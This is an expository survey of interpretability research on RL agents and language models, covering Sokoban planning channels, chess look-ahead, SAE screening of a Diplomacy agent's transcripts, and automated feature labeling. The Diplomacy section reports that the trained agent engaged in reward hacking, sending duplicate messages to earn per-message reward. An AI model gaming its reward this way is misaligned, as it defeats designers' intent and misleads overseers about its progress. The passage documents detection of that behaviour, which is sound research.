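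*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to rule out because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Removal has the same problem, because zero may be an abnormal value. If a head always contributes about 3, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, while setting it to its mean keeps that constant. Choosing zero or the mean can reverse the conclusion about what the head does. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a small experiment on one layer of a language model, setting a head to zero cut the activation of an SAE feature by 57 per cent, while setting the same head to its mean raised the activation by 7 per cent.

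An edit can change behavior through a hidden pathway that the agent doesn't normally use. The best safeguard is to use values that the network produces itself. Swapping in values from another situation does this, although it can still create combinations that never occur, such as 11 channels that represent the cheese on the left while the rest of the network represents it on the right. A researcher who steers the agent by setting values directly can keep them within the range seen in normal play, try several strengths, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. None of this proves that the edit works through the agent's normal pathway, but a hidden one is less likely if removal, swapping and moderate steering all support the same conclusion.

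The other main objection is that some concepts cannot change one at a time. A pinned chess queen, for example, cannot leave the line of attack without exposing its king to check. For such cases, McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the activations that a probe uses to detect that the queen can be captured, then checking which other concepts change in later layers. This would test whether the network uses that information, but it would not show how the network responds to a real position in which the queen is safe, and it might push the network into an incoherent state. A partial remedy is to collect positions in which the queen is in danger but not pinned, and take the replacement activations from similar positions in which it is safe. If the rules of the game make two concepts inseparable, the hypothesis should be about the pair.

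### When to drop a candidate

A single failed test is rarely enough to reject a candidate, but a researcher cannot keep testing every pattern indefinitely. It is reasonable to stop when any of these holds:

- On new episodes, the label predicts the pattern's activity, or the pattern predicts the agent's behaviour, no better than the base rate does. The label is then wrong, and the pattern deserves at most one more attempt at naming.
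- Removing the pattern has no effect larger than a minimum fixed in advance, in a test with enough runs to detect such an effect. The test should include moments when the agent is undecided, and the researcher should also have removed the pattern together with its most likely substitutes.
- Random directions or channels, changed by the same amount, have an equally large effect.
- The pattern affects behaviour only at values far outside the normal range, or only under one method of removal.
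- Swapping in activations from inputs where the named property is the same changes behaviour as much as swapping in those where it differs. The pattern may then matter to the agent for some other reason, so the researcher should drop the explanation and keep the pattern.

A pattern that fails causal tests may still be useful as a warning sign, like the features that predict when a robot is about to fail. The researcher should record it as a correlate and list the tests it failed, so that nobody later mistakes it for part of the mechanism.

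## Has such a search led to an account of how an agent computes something?

Researchers have come closest to a full account with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They have found where the agent stores its plan, which weights lengthen the plan, and how the agent gives up a route that runs into a wall. For a Leela chess network, researchers have shown that the choice of a move depends on information about a later move and found one path by which that information travels, but they don't know the algorithm. In both cases, researchers guessed what to look for before the automated search, and neither result started from NMF or a sparse autoencoder.

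### Signs of planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a worker in a small walled grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. A good player has to think ahead because the worker cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for this game without giving it a model of the rules or a search procedure. The agent, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), uses convolutional layers with a memory that lasts from one move to the next. The version that researchers later analyzed has three layers of 32 channels each and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick.

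Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects on behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, their agent solved 99 per cent of unseen levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, an agent whose design includes simulated futures. After 20 million steps, it solved 80 per cent, while none of the six alternatives had passed 25 per cent.

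Researchers give the agent time to think by showing it the first image several times and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network to the same design in 2024, and six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, with larger gains on levels that have long solutions. A big enough collection of rules of thumb might also produce all of these effects, so the behaviour was a reason to look inside the network but did not establish how it worked.

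### Probes for intended moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began with a hypothesis about the form a plan would take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on its neighbours, so they expected the agent to plan square by square. They specified two concepts before training any probe:

- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never".
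- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".

A program can label both once an episode is over, because the agent's actions are then known. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and recorded 3,000 episodes to train the probes and 1,000 to test them. Each probe used only the 32 activations of one layer at one square. They did far better than probes of the raw board, and including the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The agent therefore represents its intentions for a square in the activations at that square.

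Bush and colleagues then inspected the probes' predictions visually, drawing them as arrows on the board and watching them change. Several chains of arrows grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, a chain first took a direct route that was impossible and then changed to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

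To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

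| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so some directions must have redirected the agent quite often. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, each used in eight orientations.

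The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on much harder levels. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they changed the activations h just enough for the probe to give a chosen score α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's list of weights. Editing the box directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent when any of the three other directions counted as a success. The looser criterion allows for pushes that would ruin the level. For the agent's own directions, the figures were only 7 and 21 per cent, although the probe predicted those directions fairly well.

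They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before an irreversible push, and that its decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster while it is circling. The circling seems to give it time to plan. A probe for the value of each plan found nothing usable, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not compare several plans and pick the best.

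### From probes to single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand instead of using probes. They found that many channels already represent a direction of movement.

| Group | What a high activation on a square means | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
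| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move, at its own square or across the board | 8 |
| Entity | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Many channels are shifted by a square or two from the real layout, so someone who laid one directly over the board might have misread it. A program found each shift by trying every offset of up to two squares and keeping the one at which a linear model best predicted the channel from the board and the agent's future moves. The researchers then checked the shifts by hand.

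The same predictions give a rough check on the labels. On average, they correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined channels. Predictions from the board alone did not reach 0.2 for any channel, so future moves clearly matter. But the unlabelled channels averaged 0.40, not far below the combined ones. The evidence is therefore better for the single-direction labels than for the label "combined path", which covers nearly half of the path channels.

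For the causal test, the researchers rewrote the channels 10,000 times to try to make the agent take a different action. Editing the next-action channels worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. For the agent-movement channels, the success rate was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

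### How the network builds and changes a plan

Once the channels had labels, the researchers could read the weights that connect them. In outline, the network works as follows.

1. Store. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel stands for a future push to the right from that square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels about 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.
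2. Start. Weights that read the board activate path channels beside the boxes and beside the targets.
3. Extend. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy an activation to the neighbouring square. Some extend a path forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Weaker weights copy into the channel for another direction, which produces a turn. Since the weights for going straight are larger, paths mostly turn when they cannot continue.
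4. Stop. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative amounts, which cancel any activation that would carry the path too far.
5. Revise. A negative activation at a dead end spreads back along the path through the same kernels. The path weakens until another route from an earlier junction takes over.
6. Choose. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains.
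7. Act. The box path passes to the agent-movement channels. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's own square and spread it across the board for the final layers to read. After the move, the new image cancels the step that the agent has just carried out.

Suppose a box stands at the left end of a seven-square corridor and the target is at the right end. The box needs six pushes, one from each of squares 1 to 6. The "box right" channel first becomes active on squares 1 and 6. One extension adds squares 2 and 5, and a second adds 3 and 4, which completes the path. Building the path only from the box would have taken five extensions.

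The researchers tested several of these steps. In one large level, a path ran into a wall, and the network backtracked and tried another route. When they made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this edit at places in 512 levels where a path had faded next to a negative activation. The edit kept the path from fading in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 49 per cent for short-term ones, where negative activations also have other causes. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

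The account also led to the prediction that the network would choose a longer path if that path connected first, which would be hard to guess from watching the agent. If the network settles on the first path to connect, it has no direct preference for short paths, even though the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. It usually chooses short paths because their ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues took a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote both into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. This result would be hard to explain if the network compared lengths, though it comes from a single level.

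This may also explain why the 2024 search for a value of each plan failed. In the newer account, competing paths exist side by side and the strength of a path's activations largely serves as its value, so a probe for a separate number would have missed it.

### How much the account covers

Setting the remembered values of the 59 path channels to zero at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Long-term planning therefore depends mainly on the path channels.

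Another test used levels larger than any in training, where the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares instead of 15 × 15. As a simplified example, if each extension of the plan keeps 90 per cent of an activation, only 21 per cent is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 90 per cent to 108 per cent, so the activation no longer fades. When the factor was too large, the activations became chaotic and the plan got stuck in a loop.

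Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension kernels. To study them, the researchers wrote a program that labels a channel by how well it predicts future moves. On the original network, the program's labels for box and agent channels agreed fairly well with the manual ones (an F1 score of 73.7 per cent). The researchers also looked for the mutual suppression between directions earlier in training and found it in place after 19 million of the two billion steps.

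Several things remain unexplained:

- The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first. The account doesn't say when it switches.
- Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan wins.
- Besides the channels described here, each layer has a second store of memory, called the cell state. The analysis mostly leaves it out, although replacing it with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21 per cent.

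Taufeeque and colleagues call their result a partial reverse-engineering. They do not report writing the seven steps as a separate program and counting how often it makes the same moves as the network. That would be the most direct measure of how much of the network's behavior the steps explain, and nothing they describe seems to rule it out.

### Looking for a later move in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a Leela network considers future moves when it plays without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier network, so reward shaped it only indirectly. The researchers retrained it slightly so that it no longer needed previous board positions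 as input.

They wanted positions in which looking ahead is necessary, and used a much weaker network to find them. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning line, and applied three rules:

- The weak network gives no more than 10 per cent to each of the player's moves, so the puzzle is hard.
- Leela gives at least 50 per cent to each of those moves, so there is a success to explain.
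- The weak network gives at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply, so the line is predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles passed. In a typical one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Both players' moves are counted, so the rook's move is the third in the line.

The main experiment used activation patching, replacing some of Leela's activations with those from a slightly altered board. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those on which Leela rated the winning move much lower but the weak network's rating hardly changed, then chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The chosen alteration therefore affects information about the position that Leela uses but the weak network does not.

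The researchers then patched every square in every layer, one at a time. This took 960 replacements per puzzle, or about 21.6 million in all, but none of their experiments ran for more than a few hours on a fast graphics processor. In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, as expected. In late layers, the square where the first move lands had the largest effect, and in between, the square where the third move lands did. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

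### What the attention heads do

A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights, called attention entries, which determine how much information each square receives from each other square. The researchers patched the network's 360 heads one at a time and singled out L12H12, a head in layer 12. It carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Vasil Georgiev, one of the researchers, had noticed this head in exploratory experiments and guessed its function.

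To test the guess, they set just that one entry to zero. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, which is striking for a single number. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. Still, in most puzzles zeroing the one entry lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5, so the network presumably has other routes to the correct move.

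The researchers also inspected attention patterns by hand and found 78 heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. Blocking the information these heads take from that square lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

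Finally, they built a probe with the same form as the head's attention. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (Uh_y)·(Vh_t)

where h_y holds the activations at y, h_t those at the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned tables. The square with the highest score is the prediction for the third move. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. Its accuracy applies to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is predictable, so it would probably be lower in ordinary play.

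In 83 per cent of the puzzles, up from 47 per cent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining 17 per cent, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

### What later studies of the chess network found

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues found, was the most important in one common type of puzzle, where the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player then moves elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When the second move lands on a different square from the first, no single head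 stood out.

Cruz also extended the search to later moves. In most types of puzzle, the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move. A probe predicted the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, but still better than it could from a random network. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, damaging the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. It is not known how the network compares them.

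*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the same network on puzzles that it gets wrong. The researchers applied the part of the network that chooses the final move to the activations after each layer, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the solution but the final layer did not. All the signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe predicted the third move in up to 79 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent of the solved puzzles.

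The last layers seem to replace the solution with a safer move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Steering the network after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 72 per cent of the lost solutions.

Their explanation is that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. The steering result is not very specific evidence for this. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit recovered 62 per cent of the lost solutions, but it also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which it could not have done just by removing an override. The edit probably also makes the network's play bolder in general, which helps because so many puzzles involve sacrifices.

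Even so, the study shows that the look-ahead findings don't always predict which move the network will play. In these puzzles, it represents the winning line but doesn't play the winning move. All the causal evidence about look-ahead in these three studies also comes from one network, whereas researchers have found the Sokoban channels in five.

### What the search contributed

| Stage | Done by a program | Done by people |
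|---|---|---|
| Sokoban: finding a plan | Labelled future moves and fitted the probes | Chose the two concepts, watched plans form |
| Sokoban: finding the channels | Estimated how far each channel was shifted | Inspected and labelled 96 channels |
| Sokoban: explaining the algorithm | Averaged the weights between labelled channels | Interpreted the weights, designed test levels |
| Chess: choosing positions | Filtered puzzles, generated altered boards | Set the thresholds by looking at examples |
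| Chess: locating the information | Patched 64 squares in 15 layers | Proposed that moves are stored on their squares |
| Chess: finding the heads | Patched 360 heads | Guessed what L12H12 does, sorted the piece heads |

In Sokoban, the hypothesis that channels represent future moves saved more work than the search did. Probes had already shown that the agent stores future directions square by square. Ninety-six channels are few enough to inspect one by one, but only if the researcher knows what to look for. A channel for future pushes can be highly active on a square of empty floor, and someone who looked only at the frames where it was most active, without the moves that followed, might well have called it noise. The program that labels channels automatically was in fact used last, and although it could have produced much of the list, someone first had to think of using future moves as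 the label.

The chess sweep depended less obviously on a hypothesis. The program patched all 64 squares, but the third move lands on h4 in one puzzle and on c7 in another, so an average for each square of the board would have blurred the effect. The effect became clear when the researchers grouped the squares by their role in the winning line, which they did because they already suspected that the network stores moves there. Heads need no such grouping, since L12H12 is the same head in every puzzle. A sweep can pick it out of 360 heads without any theory of look-ahead, so here the search clearly could save a person time.

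Label-free methods have a weaker record in these two games. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the Sokoban network in 2024, but its features were no better than single channels. In hindsight, this was a useful hint, because the single channels turned out to hold the plan. Lin and colleagues have used modules similar to sparse autoencoders to find many readable features in a newer Leela network, but the look-ahead studies began from the squares of known moves.

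Elsewhere, the label-free search in CoinRun probably got furthest. NMF led to a saw detector, and removing it made the agent run into saws. This identifies a part of the network and its purpose, but doesn't explain how the network combines a saw's position with the agent's speed to time a jump. Other searches have explained less. For example, there are factors in AlphaZero's later blocks that remain unexplained.

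The Sokoban network is now a fair test of label-free searches because much of the answer is known. A researcher could run semi-NMF, which allows negative activations, on the network and give the results to someone who has not read the channel labels. The researcher would then count how many of the 30 single-direction channels the search returned, and how many of those the person recognised as plans.

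## Does screening help the people who investigate?

In the Sokoban and chess studies, people supplied most of the ideas, and the programs mainly saved them work. Screening is worth doing only if people who start from a list of candidate patterns find more, or find it sooner, than people who read rollouts or look at randomly chosen units.

Reading rollouts is a good alternative to screening when a behaviour is common. Someone who reads 20 random rollouts has an 88 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 10 per cent of rollouts, but only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 per cent. Screening is therefore most useful for finding rare behaviours, and gradual changes that a reader would miss in a small sample.

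### Searching the transcripts of a Diplomacy agent

The most direct evidence comes from a language-model agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate in written messages. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, to play as France. The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases.

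One of the two training runs, each 25 batches long, improved the agent's play. Most of the analysis used 900 transcripts from that run. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so reading them all would take a person more than a year of full-time work.

The researchers did not look inside the agent. They ran its transcripts through a different language model, Gemma 3 27B, for which a pretrained SAE with 262,000 features was available. The features therefore describe the text the agent wrote, not how the agent computed it. The search had four steps:

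1. Record. They fed each transcript to Gemma in overlapping chunks and kept up to 100 of the most active features per token.
2. Rank. For each feature, they combined its activations on the agent's own words into one number per transcript, then correlated that number with the training step. They used four ways of combining and two kinds of correlation.
3. Label. A language model described each leading feature and rated from 1 to 5 how much it might reveal about the agent's behaviour.
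4. Group. They dropped features rated below 3, and a language model grouped the rest by meaning and context. Each group, called a meta-feature, became a hypothesis about how the agent had changed.

Eight scores for each of 262,000 features make about two million comparisons, so the leading features needed further testing.

The second method used no features. One language model shortened each transcript to about 10,000 tokens, then summarised each batch of shortened transcripts. Another read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses. This is the closest the study comes to reading the behaviour directly, although a language model did the reading instead of a person.

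### What the two methods found

The SAE mostly found habits of wording. As training went on, the agent more often posed as Napoleon or an emperor, switched languages mid-conversation, issued ultimatums, and divided the map into "my" and "your" territory. The summaries revealed broader changes, such as a focus on attacking Germany, riskier openings, and peace proposals sent just before an attack.

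Both methods also found problems in the game software. Some features were active on failed tool calls and validation errors, and the summaries described the agent's confusion when the game's stated phase did not match its actual state.

The SAE also identified a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. One feature marked duplicate messages, which were to be expected because each message earns 0.02 points. While investigating this by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text searches confirmed both behaviors. This is the study's best example of screening providing leads, because the researchers discovered the diary duplication while following up on the feature for messages.

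Another lead came from comparing the two runs, which earned similar rewards until batch 9. From batch 6 onward, a classifier using 20 features could tell their transcripts apart with an AUROC of at least 0.8. A single feature was responsible, and it marked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The unsuccessful run never learned to use this tool. Counting calls to the tool would probably have given the same warning, but only if someone had thought to count them. It is also unclear how well the warning would work on a new run, because the comparison covered only one successful and one unsuccessful run.

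### Tests on models and people

For the automated test, Yan and colleagues paired 250-token passages, one from the first five batches and one from the last five. Three language models judged which passage in each pair came earlier, once with the hypothesis being tested and once without it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the models' accuracy, and 26 of the 29 meta-features passed.

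This 90 per cent result shows that the judge can recognise a pattern from its description, but not that the pattern separates early from late play in ordinary text. The passage from the stage where the behaviour should be common came from text in which the feature was active, while the other was chosen at random. A judge who has read that talk of Napoleon increases can therefore choose the passage that mentions Napoleon. The researchers also tried drawing both passages at random, but they give no separate result for meta-features.

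In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each. They judged whether a hypothesis was worth exploring and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

The second study tested whether hypotheses improved people's judgement. Each of 32 volunteers judged which passage came later in training for up to five pairs, first without a hypothesis and then with one. The study covered 18 hypotheses and collected 277 answers. Without a hypothesis, people were right about 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The last column below averages the published accuracies for each source.

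| Source of hypotheses | Passed automated test | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Volunteers' accuracy with hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-features | 90% | 85% | 83% | 57% |
| Individual features | 45% | 63% | 72% | Not tested |
| Summaries | 21% | 90% | 86% | 32% |

The experts gave the summaries the highest ratings, but volunteers did worst with them. Accuracy again averaged about 48 per cent across all 18 hypotheses, so having a hypothesis made no overall difference. Accuracy on individual hypotheses ranged from 100 per cent for claims about territory to 0 per cent for the claim that trouble with submitting orders declined.

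These individual results are very rough because each hypothesis received only about eight answers, and with so few, chance alone can move a result by 35 percentage points in either direction. Even so, people scored low on all three hypotheses that described something becoming less common (25, 20 and 0 per cent). Some volunteers may have chosen whichever passage showed the behaviour, overlooking that it was supposed to decline. In that case, the low scores would reflect the wording of the task rather than a problem with the features.

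### How a sound feature can fail to help

A feature can change reliably over training and still be nearly useless for judging a single passage. Suppose a behaviour appears in 2 per cent of early passages and 6 per cent of late ones. In 1,000 passages of each kind, it would appear in about 20 early passages and 60 late ones, a difference far too large to be chance. But someone trying to tell which of two passages is the late one would see the behaviour in neither passage in 92 per cent of pairs, and would have to guess. Their expected accuracy across all pairs would be 52 per cent.

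Something like this happened with the foreign-language hypothesis, where several pairs contained no foreign language. Yan and colleagues add that some features were too subtle for people to distinguish in a short survey. The summaries had a different problem, because they described strategies that unfold over a whole game, which 250 tokens cannot show. The developers' high ratings for the summaries may still have been reasonable, since deciding what to investigate is a different task from dating a passage.

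Yan and colleagues also tried the findings on an untrained agent. They added ten behaviours, each with three example messages, to its prompt. The average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2 per cent.

The evidence for this gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. The researchers describe ten games per condition, but their test statistic of 2.91 matches 20 games per condition. With ten, it would be 2.06, just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. Two of the ten behaviours, hostility to Germany and risk-taking, correspond to hypotheses from the summaries, not the SAE. The example messages alone might also have improved play, so a useful control would have been a prompt with the same number of messages from the trained agent but no stated findings.

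### One SAE before and after training

Researchers studying how training changes the agent itself have to compare activations from different versions of it. Separately trained SAEs make this difficult because their features do not correspond. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* avoids the problem by training one SAE on pooled activations from a language model and its later checkpoints, then applying it unchanged to every version. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

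In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned to solve mathematics problems and earned reward only for correct answers in a required format. About ten features accounted for most of the drift. Those that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, while some that weakened marked the objects and units in a problem. The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model.

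| Measure | Original model | Directions added | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The model mainly learned to put its answers in the required format. The first and last columns show this without an SAE, so scoring the answers with and without the format requirement would have been enough to find it. The SAE added evidence about the mechanism by showing that a few directions near the end of the network can produce the same change, whereas random directions did not.

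Because every version received the same prompts and used the same dictionary, a difference in a feature's activation must come from changes in the network's weights. But several things limit what the comparison can attribute to training:

- The SAE leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could miss important changes.
- The drift measurements cover only the last token of each prompt, not the reasoning that follows.
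- Drift under different RL algorithms had an average correlation of only 0.42, so much of it depends on the particular training run.
- The removal experiments gave clear results only for the smallest of three models.

The search also found features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent. But keeping them highly active in the original model raised its accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, compared with the 34 gained through RL. The features are necessary for some of the model's arithmetic, but they do not explain how training improved it. To separate the effects of reward from those of training in general, researchers would also need to compare the RL-trained model with one trained to imitate well-formatted answers.

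### Automatic labels

Nobody can label 262,000 features by hand, so the labeling has to be automated. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method. A language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, another model uses the description to predict activations on further examples, and a program combines the resulting scores for many features.

Researchers score descriptions in several ways. In simulation, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the model identifies which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether marked tokens fit the description. Detection is cheaper than simulation, and one widely used system cut costs roughly 150-fold by combining it with open models. A good score on new examples is some evidence that a description fits more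 than the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

However, the scores are unreliable for choosing which features to inspect. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a different random sample of activating examples, the top ten features by simulation or detection score overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not notice the problem.

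Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and 0.75 or more counts as good. For detection on the smaller model, reliability across random samples was 0.18. By a standard formula, a researcher would need to average about 14 samples to reach 0.75. For simulation, reliability was about zero, so averaging is unlikely to help. Rewording a description had much less effect on either score than changing the sample did.

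A high score may also reflect how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Most activating examples were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The 0.979 figure is uncertain because Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked. There was also no sign that the language models used this shortcut.

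Chen also tested descriptions on ordinary text cut at random places. When scored by simulation, real descriptions got 0.331 and shuffled ones 0.013, so the descriptions do contain information about the features. Anyone using automatic labels should run the same comparison. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) instead proposes leaving out the description and testing whether a feature's examples belong together, for instance by hiding an unrelated one among them.

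This evidence comes from language models. For game and robot agents, where the examples are images or video clips, there is little evidence beyond the robot study by Rogers and colleagues.

### Agents that carry out the inspection

Language-model agents can now attempt more of the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates extracting SAE features, explaining them and testing hypotheses. It is difficult to know whether such an agent's conclusions are right.

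Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers whose circuits were known in advance. Their agent received the location of each circuit, examined its components one at a time, proposed what each did and tested the proposal by intervening. The best of four language models identified the general role of 79 per cent of the components correctly, choosing from five options. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44 per cent. The detailed descriptions were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

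The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because the test plan was incomplete, the code did not run or the results did not settle the question. In one case, only 52 per cent of a model's attempts to run code succeeded. The circuits they studied had about two components on average, far fewer than a circuit in a trained game agent is likely to have.

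Giving an agent more freedom to experiment does not necessarily improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, but did about as well as a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

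Agreement with published findings is also a doubtful measure of success. The underlying model appeared to have memorised at least one of the circuits, and some of the human explanations were questionable. For example, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to that token in only 42 per cent of cases. Newer language models have since replaced those used in both studies, so agents may now do better.

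For now, people have to choose what to investigate, decide whether a test could disprove a hypothesis, and check that an apparent success is not an artefact. In RL they often also have to design levels or positions that distinguish between explanations. An AI coding agent can write the code for these, but someone has to notice that they are needed, as with the coins and walls in CoinRun. A person should also look at the material around a candidate pattern, as Yan and colleagues did when they found the duplicate diary entries.

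### Search or something simpler?

The case for label-free search is that it can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Probably nobody would have written a test for Napoleonic role-play before training began. Yan and colleagues later tracked this behaviour with keyword counts and text embeddings, but they chose the keywords after the search had suggested what to look for. Their results therefore don't show that these simpler measures would have found the behaviour on their own.

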